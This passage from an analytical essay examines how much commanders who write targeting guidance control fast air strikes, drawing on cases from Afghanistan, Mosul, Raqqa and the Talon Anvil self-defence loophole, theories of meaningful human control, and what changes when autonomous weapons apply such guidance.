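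NATO's military lawyers explained to Human Rights Watch how planned strikes differed from strikes called in by troops under fire. In a planned strike, analysts could study a target over time and learn who lived nearby. The pilot also had to identify the target by sight, which gave a last chance to notice civilians and call off the attack. When a platoon was pinned down beside a village, there was no such study to draw on, and the pilot relied on what a soldier under fire could see and report by radio.

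The higher civilian death toll from unplanned strikes seems the best evidence that preparation protects civilians, but it is weaker than it looks because the toll also depends on how many strikes of each kind there were. If 90% of strikes were unplanned and both kinds were equally dangerous, unplanned strikes would still cause about 90% of the deaths. The circumstances also differed. Planners could pick an isolated compound and wait for an empty road, whereas in unplanned strikes the Taliban had often chosen where to fight, and according to Human Rights Watch (2008) they used civilians as shields. Some of the gap would probably have remained even if every platoon had received complete target information in advance.

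Although commanders could not plan a firefight, they could change what soldiers were allowed to request during one. They had made some changes after civilian deaths rose sharply in July 2007, and Human Rights Watch thought these had reduced the rate of such deaths. NATO issued further tactical directives in September and December 2008. In a statement carried by Common Dreams (2009), Human Rights Watch welcomed the directives but warned that sending 20,000 to 30,000 more troops without further changes might lead to more deaths.

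General Stanley McChrystal, the new American commander of NATO's forces in Afghanistan, issued the best-known directive in July 2009. He allowed air attacks on residential compounds only under narrow conditions, most of them secret, and told leaders to weigh what a strike would gain against the support it would lose among Afghans. In practice, troops often withdrew from fights they could have won with a bomb. The directive still allowed strikes in self-defence when no other option was available.

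United Nations counts suggest that the directive reduced civilian deaths from air attacks. Attacks by NATO and its Afghan allies killed 552 civilians in 2008, 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010, although the number of foreign troops roughly doubled between the start of 2009 and the end of 2010. The directive was not the only cause, because where the troops fought and how closely NATO investigated deaths also changed. But the fall of more than half from 2009 to 2010 is hard to explain without it.

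Many soldiers believed that the directive led to more American deaths. Deaths rose from just over 300 in 2009 to about 500 in 2010, but tens of thousands of extra troops had arrived and were attacking Taliban strongholds. Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied civilian casualties for the US military, found no sign in the data that limiting civilian harm had put US troops in more danger. The political scientist Luke Condra and colleagues estimated in 2010 that a typical incident in which NATO forces killed civilians left two dead and led to six additional violent incidents in the same district over the next six weeks.

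If that is right, restraint may save soldiers on balance and still leave a platoon that is denied an airstrike worse off, because the soldiers saved later may be in another unit. An average doesn't show whether a particular squad should have had air support. But it does support having higher commanders set such a rule, since soldiers under fire can't be expected to weigh attacks that may happen six weeks later.

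Unwritten rules became a problem again when officers below McChrystal added their own restrictions, and some troops came to believe that the directive forbade things it allowed. When General David Petraeus replaced him in 2010, he reissued the directive with a sentence forbidding subordinates to tighten it without his approval. This was a simple remedy for the problem Kindley had seen over Mazar-i-Sharif nine years earlier, but it works only if the order reaches the person with the radio.

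### Mosul and Raqqa: authority moves towards the front

The war against Islamic State, the armed group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, began with strict limits on air strikes. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American research group that promotes air power, argued that these limits were excessive. It said Central Command had mistaken an emerging state for an insurgency and had hampered a capable air force by insisting on avoiding civilian deaths.

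Commanders loosened the limits in 2016, accepting up to ten probable civilian casualties in some areas. Fighter Sweep's *Amended ROE Expands Air War Against Daesh*, a post on a military aviation blog, adds that these areas changed with the time, the place and the value of the targets, and that the riskiest attacks still needed White House approval. That December the coalition also let American advisers near the front call in some strikes without going through a headquarters in Baghdad. Iraqi troops were then fighting street by street for Mosul, where well over half a million people remained.

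One strike there killed at least 105 civilians, and the level of approval does little to explain why. On 17 March 2017, Iraqi soldiers asked for help against two snipers on the roof of a house in western Mosul. American staff chose a 500-pound bomb, which they expected to damage only the top floor, but the building collapsed. A US military investigation concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State fighters had placed inside, though some residents disputed this. It also found that neither the Iraqis nor the Americans knew that families were sheltering in the house. A general in Baghdad with the same information would probably have approved the same bomb. He might have asked whether two snipers were worth destroying a house in a crowded district, but nothing in the casualty estimate would have prompted him to.

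In Raqqa, Islamic State's capital in Syria, the US-led coalition fought from June to October 2017 with very few American troops on the ground. Amnesty International and the monitoring group Airwars later counted more than 1,600 civilians killed by coalition bombs and shells, while the coalition had acknowledged 159. Much of the gap comes from different methods of investigation. The coalition relied largely on its own video and strike records, while Amnesty's researchers visited the ruins and interviewed survivors.

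RAND's 2022 study, *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts*, found that American forces took the law of armed conflict seriously but could have done more to limit civilian harm. It attributed much of the damage to decisions made at a much higher level than individual strikes. The coalition relied on a lightly armed local force that needed heavy fire support, and it surrounded the city, which made it hard for civilians to leave. Those decisions were also, in a sense, guidance set in advance. They probably mattered more than who approved each strike, since officers can keep every strike within a casualty limit and still destroy a whole street.

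In both battles, officers received more authority just as the fighting moved into dense cities, so deaths would probably have risen under the old rules too. Without a record of which strikes the old approvers would have refused, nobody can separate the effect of delegation from that of urban fighting.

### A strike cell and the self-defence rule

The delegated system in Syria still required checks. Before an ordinary attack, staff might have to watch a place for hours to identify the enemy and look for civilians. An attack in self-defence required far less checking, because soldiers could die during the delay.

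According to a New York Times investigation published in December 2021, a secret American unit called Talon Anvil used this difference to avoid the longer checks. Soldiers from the elite Delta Force ran the unit, which at times had fewer than 20 people and picked targets for aircraft around the clock from 2014 to 2019. Former members and colleagues told the newspaper that from about 2017 the unit described most of its strikes as self-defence, including strikes on places far from any fighting. It reasoned that an enemy fighter anywhere might eventually threaten allied troops, which would make almost any strike in a war self-defence.

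The same newspaper had reported a month earlier that, by late 2018, the cell's parent task force was claiming self-defence for about 80% of its strikes, according to an Air Force officer who reviewed them. Some pilots refused to drop bombs on targets they thought doubtful, and analysts who watched the drone video complained to their superiors. Former colleagues said the cell sometimes turned the drone's camera away just before a bomb hit so that there would be no record of the result.

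Larry Lewis, who had seen the Pentagon's casualty data, told the newspaper that civilians were dying in Syria at ten times the rate he had tracked in similar operations in Afghanistan. General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the campaign, denied that the deaths came from any lack of care and blamed the misfortunes of war. Most of the witnesses were anonymous, and Lewis was comparing a war in cities with one fought largely in villages. The overall pattern is still credible because several people in different jobs described the same habit.

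Self-defence had been used this way before. At Kunduz in Afghanistan in 2009, two months after McChrystal's directive, a German colonel obtained American jets by falsely reporting that his troops were in contact with the enemy. Whoever describes the situation decides which checks apply, so people will put cases that don't belong there into a category with light checks. A person in a hurry can stretch a standard such as "imminent threat" without writing anything false. A casualty threshold creates a similar temptation, but an officer who wants a lower estimate has to change a number that someone else can recalculate.

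Better wording would help a little. A rule could limit self-defence to attacks already under way or expected within minutes, but crews would still have to judge under pressure whether an attack qualified, and too tight a rule would get soldiers killed. Checking the labels afterwards seems more promising. When four in five strikes are recorded under an exception meant for emergencies, a reviewer can tell that something is wrong without knowing the truth about each strike, and the Air Force officer did so from the records.

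### The pressure to delegate further

Military planners now expect wars with too many strikes for a senior officer to approve each one. RUSI quotes one European general who hopes to identify 3,000 targets a day, or one every 29 seconds. If an officer took ten minutes to check and approve each target, the work would take 500 hours a day and require about 21 officers on duty at all times. An army could find that many officers, but not all of them would be generals, so commanders would have to delegate approval. Whether each strike is checked properly would depend on how many people they assign to the work.

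RUSI concludes that in a large war, mid-level or even junior commanders in the field will have to decide most strikes, especially those on targets of opportunity. British ministers and officials are used to following sensitive operations closely, after two decades of counter-terrorism in which staff might spend weeks planning one. The researchers expect them to find the change hard, because pictures of a strike now reach social media immediately and the public then wants answers from ministers. Ministers may therefore accept less risk just when they need to delegate more. If they cannot get used to delegating more, the researchers say, they should at least set more precise limits beforehand.

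A minister who can't see individual strikes can still decide which targets junior officers may attack and how much harm they may risk. Experience in Afghanistan and Iraq suggests that approving strikes this way can work, provided someone rehearses it and checks that the people on the radios understand it. That experience gives much less reason to think that precise limits will help junior officers identify what they are looking at.

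Bad communications are another reason to delegate. In 2001 the links between Afghanistan and Tampa were so good that senior staff watched live drone video and telephoned down with suggestions. General Charles Horner, who had run the 1991 air war, called this the "8,000-mile screwdriver". Such links may fail against a stronger enemy. The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) cites US Marine Corps doctrine that degraded communications are normal and that authority should move to subordinate leaders when central direction becomes impractical, with the commander's intent keeping their actions coordinated. An officer who has lost contact cannot refer hard cases upwards, so the guidance has to set out what he should do in them. The safest default for an unrecognised truck with people around it is to hold fire.

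Some officers and officials who spoke to RUSI doubted that Britain needed such rigorous legal and ethical safeguards, because its likely enemies would not feel bound by them. The team building Britain's new digital targeting network has adopted the principle that legal and ethical checks must speed operations up and never slow them down. The researchers object that any check is an extra step and so takes time. They are mostly right, although a check finished before a war, such as clearing a missile for use on a drone, can save time during a strike. Four technology and defence companies, including Thales and Leonardo, supported the study, which makes its scepticism about speed more notable. The study rests on interviews, and the researchers acknowledge that there is little public data on whether militaries carried out enough checks in recent campaigns.

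US policy has become less restrictive since 2025. Early that year Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth relaxed the rules for strikes outside recognised war zones, so commanders needed White House approval less often. He also dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. The Pentagon then cut the offices that worked on protecting civilians, in favour of what Hegseth called "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". RUSI finds it difficult to separate those cuts from the civilian toll of the 2026 war with Iran, but the public record does not show that the missing staff would have caught the error at Minab.

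Not all the written guidance has moved in the same direction. The Air Force's May 2026 targeting manual added requirements on civilian harm, but these will have little effect if nobody has the job of applying them. The offices that the Pentagon cut had been set up partly to collect data on civilian deaths across campaigns and find patterns in them. From those patterns, someone might notice that a unit was calling nearly everything self-defence.

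## Whether setting the guidance counts as controlling the strike

The commanders above Talon Anvil set guidance without controlling the strikes. They had rules for ordinary attacks, but the unit called most of its strikes self-defence, so those rules had little effect on whom it hit. The planners of the Fordow strike, by contrast, settled almost everything before the crews took off. Most fast strikes fall between these two cases, and lawyers, philosophers and officers disagree about how much the people who set the guidance control those strikes.

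### What control means

Human control is the influence people have over whether and when force is used, and against what. One person's share of it depends on how the outcome would have differed if that person had decided differently. For example, a commander puts missile launchers at the top of the priority list, so a duty officer moves a drone, and the drone crew keep sight of a launcher they would otherwise have lost. The commander controlled that part of the outcome. The influence also has to work as the person intended. A clerk who mistypes a digit in the coordinates changes where the bomb falls but does not control it.

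People can cause an outcome without controlling it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. The attack can't happen unless that person presses the button, but they have neither the information nor the options to steer it.

People can also authorise a strike without controlling it. An official who would sign any request authorises every strike but has no effect on which ones take place.

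Being answerable for a strike means having to explain it or bear the consequences. A minister may have to resign over an attack that she first heard about on the news. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), by the AIV and CAVV, two councils that advise the Dutch government on international affairs and international law, suggested that states could accept strict responsibility for some weapons. A state would then be responsible for the damage even if it had taken all due care, and whether or not anyone could have prevented the harm. Criminal law usually requires more, including knowledge, intention and an opportunity to act. A commander can sincerely take full responsibility for every strike under his guidance without showing that he controlled any of them.

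### The pilot above the clouds

The person who releases the weapon may have little control over the strike. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof described a routine mission in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog that gives her own view. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain, with satellite-guided bombs. Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage, the recommended weapons, the aim points and a weather forecast.

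The flight goes through the six steps from find to assess, but the pilot has little to decide in any of them. The pilot finds the compound by flying to its coordinates. The pilot cannot see it, so identification depends on the aircraft's systems and on the staff who validated the target beforehand. Tracking a building takes no effort. The expected harm to civilians is low, so the pilot may attack without calling for approval. Within range, the computer suggests a moment for release, the pilot presses the switch and the bomb steers itself. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law.

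Ekelhof thinks the useful question is how the military organisation controls its critical targeting decisions, whatever the pilot does. In her example, people other than the pilot made the important decisions. Analysts studied the compound, lawyers and a commander validated it, and specialists chose the bomb. She calls this "distributed control". According to her, outsiders instead assume that operators control their weapons today and ask how to preserve that control as machines take over more tasks.

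Ekelhof's longer article, *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), adds an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90% of targeting work. She bases her account on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, and on courses and exercises she attended. Two Dutch ministries commissioned the research. The estimate measures labour, though, and the people who do most of the work don't necessarily have most of the control. In the invented case of the launcher and the bus, the pilot did a tiny part of the work but could have saved the passengers by holding fire.

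Ekelhof says the F-16 mission is a deliberate strike, and the example applies only partly to dynamic ones. The pilot's ignorance of the compound is tolerable because other people have studied it. On a dynamic mission, she writes, the pilot may take off knowing only which area to patrol, and then receive just enough information by radio to make an effective attack. The pilot may not learn what type of target it is. There may be no folder containing the missing information, in which case it has to come from someone on duty at the time, such as a drone crew, an analyst or a controller on the ground.

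Ekelhof would still call this distributed control. She is right that many people share the work in both kinds of targeting, and that the same objectives, law and rules of engagement apply. But her example is persuasive because the people in the chain together knew most of what mattered about the compound, and sharing a decision does not help if none of the people involved knows what is in the truck.

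### The case for control through planning

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, a chapter in a book from a NATO headquarters, gave a full defence of the view that planners control what happens later. His subject was weapons that find their own targets, but most of the argument concerns planning and applies to human crews too. In outline, it runs:

1. Every use of force has a point of no return, after which people can no longer influence its direct effects.
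2. What happens after that point depends heavily on what people decided earlier about goals, targets, weapons, area, time and conditions.
3. Whoever lets the process pass that point must be convinced that the effects will stay within orders and the law, and must otherwise postpone or cancel.
4. Planners can reduce the uncertainty until that conviction is justified, for example by shrinking the area, shortening the time or narrowing the types of target.
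5. People who decide in this way which effects may follow are controlling the use of force, even if they never judge each target at the moment of attack.
6. People who follow a process like NATO's therefore control the strikes that result.

The point of no return comes at different times for different weapons. For a sniper, it is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight, it is when they can no longer feasibly do so. For a weapon that searches an area for tanks, it is the launch. In a fast strike by a human crew, the point comes late, so the crew can use everything they have seen to make the last decision. The third premise is therefore easier to satisfy for a drone crew than for a weapon that will search alone for two hours.

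The fourth premise is the hardest to defend for fast strikes. One of about a dozen ways Roorda lists to reduce uncertainty is "limiting operations that lead to dynamic targeting situations". This is sensible advice, although an air force hunting mobile launchers cannot follow it. By giving it, Roorda comes close to admitting that planning gives the least control over targets that appear unexpectedly.

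The fifth premise depends on what control means, and the Dutch government has given the best-known official defence of the premise. Its advisers, the AIV and CAVV (2015), argued that anyone assessing human control should look at the whole targeting process, or "the wider loop". They wanted people to make informed, conscious decisions, to know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings, and to have proper training and a well-tested weapon. They also wrote that a commander who sends out a weapon that picks its own targets is judging whether to give up further direct control.

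Giving up control is sometimes a way of exercising it. A man can control where a stone lands by choosing where to let it go, provided he knows the slope. If he has never seen the slope, he has to let the stone go to find out where it will land.

Dutch ministers adopted the idea of the wider loop. In a letter on the Dutch senate's website, they said such a weapon would go into action only after people had considered the choice of target and weapon and the possible collateral damage. People would also assess the effects afterwards. According to a record of the lower house, members of the green party GroenLinks thought this was too little and wanted the government to argue for at least "on the loop" control, where a person watches the weapon and can intervene.

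The idea spread beyond the ministries. Welsh (2019) drafted treaty language that treats defining a class of targets as itself a critical function that needs a human. *The Ethics of Robotic and Autonomous Systems in a Military Context* (2021), from the HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, suggested a "system of control" involving everyone concerned with a weapon throughout its life.

By 2022 the two advisory councils had moved partway towards GroenLinks's position and wanted an explicit ban on weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. They still thought that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier in the process people should exercise control, and they wanted several people along the chain to share that control. But they also said operators should be able to watch from a distance and intervene, especially when the weapon might kill someone. The Dutch government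 (2022) acknowledged that it had long been among the countries unwilling to support a ban or new obligations.

### A target the planners never saw

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019) that the Dutch position is "largely unhelpful" for targets of opportunity, where fast strikes most depend on it. They accept that planners may have some control over an attack if they know that the target exists and can map it with reasonable certainty. But planners cannot have judged a target that nobody had found, and the conditions that made an attack acceptable may change quickly, especially where civilians live. The state then owes those civilians care, but nobody is in a position to provide it. The ICRC also said in 2019 that control in the wider loop did not adequately capture what the law requires.

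Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that control should catch errors before they lead to unlawful harm, make it possible to hold somebody accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions about life and death. Advance guidance probably helps most with accountability, because an order shows who gave it and when. It helps much less with catching an error about a particular target, such as a truck.

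Their objection concerns weapons that act alone after launch. In a fast strike by a human crew, someone is still there to notice the bus, so the objection does not show that nobody controls the strike. It does show that most of the control over the individual target belongs to the people on duty rather than to those who wrote the guidance. An army that defends a mistaken fast strike by describing its careful planning does not address how the people on duty used that control.

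Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, wants people to control individual attacks. Since 2013 it has done more than anyone to spread the phrase "meaningful human control". It argues that control weakens as a weapon operates for longer, searches a wider area, works from a broader description of its targets, or enters a place with more people and objects that fit the description. A weapon that looks for vehicles by heat and shape could hit a school bus. In 2019 the group objected to using algorithms to bind decisions in advance, because the attacker no longer considers in real time the person who may be harmed.

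How strict this demand is depends on what counts as one attack. Article 36 notes that most commentators think a single attack can include several uses of force against several targets. If an afternoon's hunt for launchers is one attack, a commander who approved the hunt could say that he controlled it, and Article 36's position would differ little from the Dutch government's. The demand is much stricter if the strike on each launcher counts as a separate attack.

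A fast strike seems to pass even the strict version if an officer approves each target. But Article 36 also says that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indication, without clarity or awareness, does not have control in any substantive sense. By that standard, it is doubtful that Ekelhof's pilot controls the attack. An officer who approves a strike because every box on a display has turned green may also lack control, unless he knows what made the boxes turn green.

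Defenders of distributed control reply that soldiers have never had the awareness critics demand. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which later published Amoroso and Tamburrini's paper, wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". The Dutch advisers answered in 2015 that people have used weapons without perfect live information since the catapult, and that only modern weapons can change course or abort after launch. A pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft often sees it only on his instruments. This is a good answer to the demand for full awareness, but a weaker one to Article 36, which asks only that the person understand what he is doing.

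Ekelhof replies that a rule about the person at the trigger would miss most of the people who exercise discretion. She warns that a treaty based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law. But Article 36 also considers the earlier stages. Its *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) looks at how governments could assess the capacity for human control when they review a new weapon, long before anyone uses it.

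Both replies also rely heavily on what armies already do, and a critic can say that armies already have too little control. The example of the pilot above the clouds shows that control is distributed, but also how much depends on a file the pilot cannot check. At Minab, having many people in the chain apparently did not help, because those who prepared the strike relied on the same outdated record.

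### Reasons and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a test of control that does not depend on how close a person is to the trigger. They adapt it from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, a man with a severe fear of open spaces may stay indoors even though he sees that he ought to go out and help someone in the street. His behaviour does not respond to a reason he accepts.

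The two philosophers apply this to people and machines working together and arrive at two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, is that the whole system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If there were children at the target, for example, the system would have to register them and the attack would have to change as a result. The second, tracing, is that at least one person who designed or uses the system can understand both what it may do and that others may rightly hold that person to account for it.

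A system can fail the tracking condition while giving the right answers. The philosophers describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. The American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 had a similar flaw. The attackers followed satellite phones, but their reasons for attacking concerned the men believed to be holding them.

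The tracing condition gives some support to the view that people can control a strike through planning. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is still responsible for it because he chose to drink and drive. In the same way, a commander can be responsible for what exhausted officers do if he wrote the order that left them no better choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept Roorda's point that control does not have to be close to its effects in space or time.

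They do not accept his confidence in existing procedures. A procedure may require a general to consider a weapon's accuracy, the civilians nearby, the quality of the software and the training of the operators, but the general may not be able to. People who rely on computers may also feel less responsible for the results. In one of their examples, nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use. The programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders know they are answerable but overestimate the weapon.

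Written guidance can produce the same gap without any machine. Suppose the staff who set a limit of five expected civilian deaths assume that the duty officer will judge proportionality in each case, while the duty officer assumes that the limit already reflects that judgement. Both can give an honest account of their work, but nobody has judged whether killing a lone lookout with a radio justifies four expected civilian deaths.

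A strike can pass the test and still be wrong, because control determines whose judgement prevails, and that judgement may be terrible. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law, and it does what he wanted, the two philosophers would say that he was in control. For the same reason, an order that allows 20 civilian deaths in a strike may give the person who issues it as much control as one that allows none.

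The test also does not specify how responsive a system has to be, and it barely addresses the passage of time. One person who understood a set of criteria when she wrote them ten years ago might technically satisfy the tracing condition. A commander or reviewer applying the test to written guidance needs a more specific standard.

### Five working conditions

No source sets out conditions for guidance in particular, but five follow fairly directly from these arguments:

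1. **The guidance rules some strikes out.** Its author has no influence if any strike that a crew might want to make fits the wording.
2. **The author could foresee the cases.** The Dutch advisers put this well in 2015 when they wrote that a commander should be able to foresee what might happen without predicting exactly what will.
3. **Someone checks that the guidance fits the case at hand.** That person also needs the power to stop the strike, or at least to delay it.
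4. **Someone detects departures.** If crews regularly depart from the guidance, the strikes follow the crews' reasons and no longer the author's.
5. **Results lead to revision.** Otherwise an author who misjudged what would happen never finds out.

To illustrate the first condition with invented numbers, suppose 100 vehicles cross a valley in a day, of which three are loaded missile launchers, 37 are other military vehicles and 60 are civilian. An order to attack only loaded launchers rules out 97 of them, and an order to attack only military vehicles rules out 60. An order to attack "threats" may rule out none, depending on what the crew regard as a threat.

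The third condition answers Amoroso and Tamburrini, since it requires a judgement made after the target appears. It also resembles a duty that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe for airline pilots. A pilot who relies on a system that steers the aircraft away from collisions should first check, or have someone else check, that it will let him do what he ought to do, and the people who build the system must make that check possible. People who write guidance have a similar duty to explain their reasons, because an officer who knows only the number five cannot tell when that number no longer makes sense.

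Talon Anvil attacked more freely than its rules were meant to allow, while the Navy pilots near Mazar-i-Sharif held back when their rules would have let them bomb. Both departures matter because the strikes did not follow the judgement of the people who wrote the rules.

Revising the guidance cannot affect the first strike under a new order, so the fifth condition tests a whole campaign. NATO's process provides for revision in the last phase of its cycle. The Dutch advisers also thought that reporting results to a command centre would strengthen control.

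All five conditions are matters of degree, and they measure only the author's share of control. Guidance that rules nothing out gives its author no control, though a careful crew may still control the strike completely. If nobody checks the guidance against the case, the crew may not be in control either. Article 36 might object that guidance could meet all five conditions and still bind a decision too early. This could happen if the person who checks the guidance has no real freedom to depart from it, so the power to stop the strike belongs in the third condition.

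### Applying the conditions to the four kinds of target

The author's share of control shrinks from scheduled to unanticipated targets, though not equally on every condition:

| Condition | Scheduled | On-call | Unscheduled | Unanticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules strikes out | All but one object at one time | All but the planned target | By the target's folder and general limits | By type, place and expected harm |
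| Author could foresee the case | Yes, unless something has changed | The target, but not where or when | The target, but not why it matters today | The type at most |
| Someone checks the fit | Possible, but easy to neglect | Crew and staff, where it appears | Duty staff, against the folder | Duty staff, from the beginning |
| Departures are detectable | Easily, against the order | Fairly easily, against the plan | Partly, against the folder and priorities | With difficulty, without a good record |
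| Results can lead to revision | Correct the record or plan | Correct the plan or triggers | Correct the folder or priority | Add or redefine a type |

For a scheduled target, a reviewer can compare where the strike landed with what the order specified. The check of the target itself is the weak point, because everyone who handles the target later has some reason to think that others have already confirmed it. If the enemy has turned a barracks into a clinic since the last photograph, a pilot above the clouds will not see the change.

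On-call targets leave more decisions to the people on duty, but those decisions are still narrow. At Sami Ghar, the planners could fairly claim to have controlled whom the gunship attacked, though not when or where.

An unscheduled target is harder to classify. If the target is an enemy leader with a detailed target folder, the planners know who he is and may know where he lives, but they do not know that he is at a wedding. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept that planners have some control over targets whose existence and position they know, but here the planners know that he exists and not where he is. The folder can also mislead the duty staff, who may assume that the attack is well prepared because the folder contains so much information about the man.

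A commander's control over strikes on unanticipated targets depends mostly on whether he has considered that type of target. If a launcher that no analyst knew about drives into view, his criteria still exclude nearly everything else on the road. He controls what kind of vehicle the crew may attack, but the crew and the analysts control whether they attack this one, because they have to identify it. A reviewer checking whether they applied the criteria properly will need the video as well as their report.

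The truck with six sealed tubes meets hardly any of the conditions. If the commander approves a strike on it, he controls the strike only as any duty officer would, with a few minutes to think and a poor picture of the truck. The guidance he wrote on the first day of the war affects the strike only by bringing the decision to him.

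## What changes when a machine applies the guidance

A program could not decide about the unknown truck by following the commander's guidance, because the guidance does not cover it. But it could look up the launcher's row in the approval matrix in a fraction of a second and approve that strike, as the chief of combat operations did. How much people would lose by letting it do so depends on how much the chief contributed.

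This leads to an argument that autonomous weapons expose a fiction about fast strikes:

1. The human judgement in a fast strike is in the guidance, and the person at the end only applies preset criteria.
2. A machine could apply the same criteria at least as well.
3. People lose no control when a machine takes over a task to which the person added no judgement.
4. A machine could therefore replace the person with no loss of control.

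Anyone who thinks control would suffer if a machine applied the guidance has to reject a premise, most obviously that guidance set in advance is enough for control. But if that premise is false, the person who applied the guidance was also contributing to control, and an army that defends its fast strikes by pointing to careful planning has been claiming too much.

That last step goes slightly too far. If the person adds something, the guidance may still have been most of human control, though not all of it. People might also lose something other than control. Shany and Shereshevsky object that a machine has no freedom to spare a lawful target, and their objection would hold even if the machine and the officer made the same strikes.

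The US government has come close to accepting the third premise. Its delegation to the UN experts on autonomous weapons said that an operator who approves a computer's recommendations by reflex exercises little or no judgement, whereas "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). Firlej and Taeihagh call this indirect control, in which people rely on a weapon because of how they designed and tested it, as opposed to direct control, in which the weapon depends on a person's input or a person can override it.

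### Guidance as software

How well a machine could apply the guidance depends on how much of it engineers can turn into software. An autonomous weapon recognises its targets by a target profile, a set of features that its sensors can read, such as the heat and outline of a launcher. Other parts of the guidance can become limits on what the weapon may do:

| Guidance | What software can do with it | What it may miss |
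|---|---|---|
| Priority list | Rank the objects it detects | A reason to change the order today |
| Positive identification | Compare an object with the target profile and require a minimum score | Decoys and unusual conditions |
| No-strike list | Refuse to aim within a set distance of a listed site | Sites that nobody listed |
| Casualty threshold | Block a strike, or refer it, if the estimate is too high | Whether the harm would be excessive |
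| Limits of area and time | Switch the weapon off outside them | Changes within them |
| Tolerance for risk | Give each risk a numerical weight | What the commander meant |

Software can probably apply some guidance better than a tired officer. In 2015 American forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed 42 people. The US Army researchers Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) attribute the attack to poor intelligence and communication, and to a failure to identify the target before firing. A program that refused to release a weapon near any hospital on its list could have prevented such a strike. It would not have helped at Minab if its list came from the same outdated database.

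Identification is harder. In the invented valley, 100 vehicles pass in a day and three are loaded launchers. Suppose a program recognises all three and mistakes only 5% of the other vehicles for launchers. Most of the vehicles it flags are still not launchers, because 5% of 97 is about five. Now suppose a second sensor also recognises every launcher and makes mistakes at the same rate, independently of the first. Requiring both to agree cuts the false alarms to about one every four days. The calculation fails if the enemy builds a decoy that fools both sensors.

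A program's confidence can mislead in the same way. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) imagines a robot vehicle whose sensor reports 95% confidence that the object ahead is an enemy truck. That figure measures how well the object matches what the program learned in training, and it may mean little if the enemy has put out cardboard wheels as decoys or if fog makes every vehicle look like a truck. Decoys fool people too, but a person may know that it is foggy.

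Limits on area and time raise a different problem, because the target can change before the weapons arrive. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published on the legal website Just Security, describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks 20 minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft spotted it. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks presumed to have belonged to the formation, even within the assigned area. According to the article, this would arguably break the link with the original human judgement, which was about the formation.

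A human crew could radio back and ask when guidance is unclear. Drones without a link need the answer in advance, and if the commander does not give one, the programmer's default setting will apply. An advantage of writing guidance for machines is therefore that somebody has to answer questions that guidance for people can leave vague. The danger is that a programmer will answer them in the commander's place without realising that they are questions about whom to kill.

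### What the officer adds

An officer may understand what the commander meant as well as what he wrote. US Army commanders check this with two kinds of briefing, which Madison and colleagues count among the ways commanders exercise control today. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to carry it out, including the risks, and the commander corrects them. Language models can also restate an order in ordinary prose and propose a plan, but a good summary is weak evidence of how a system will behave when something unexpected happens. The same is true of a good summary from a new lieutenant, though the commander can also draw on their shared training and a fair idea of how people think.

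An officer can also refuse. Some pilots would not bomb targets that Talon Anvil gave them because they thought the targets doubtful. A drone given the same targets and the same self-defence label would have attacked. The pilots' refusals gave the people who wrote the guidance more control only by accident, but they gave others a check on a unit that was abusing the rules. Such a check is most valuable when the guidance itself is bad, and worth very little where nobody ever refuses.

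Rules also leave some things out. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that soldiers can read a scene, whereas a computer only compares patterns. A child crouching beside a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to tell which. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to misidentify, but not in close combat on the ground.

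Ramos's own experience supports giving officers better tools more clearly than it supports his claim that people notice what machines miss. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gunners confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The three sources agreed, so a preset rule requiring three would also have allowed the shot. He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

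Cases that no rule covers support that claim better. Suppose the launcher's crew hang a white sheet from the cab. The drone crew will probably understand at once that they are surrendering, even if the guidance doesn't mention sheets. Modern AI systems can interpret pictures like this too, so the claim that a machine can't notice such things is weaker than it was ten years ago. It is much less certain how reliably a small weapon would do this through smoke, against an enemy who might be faking surrender.

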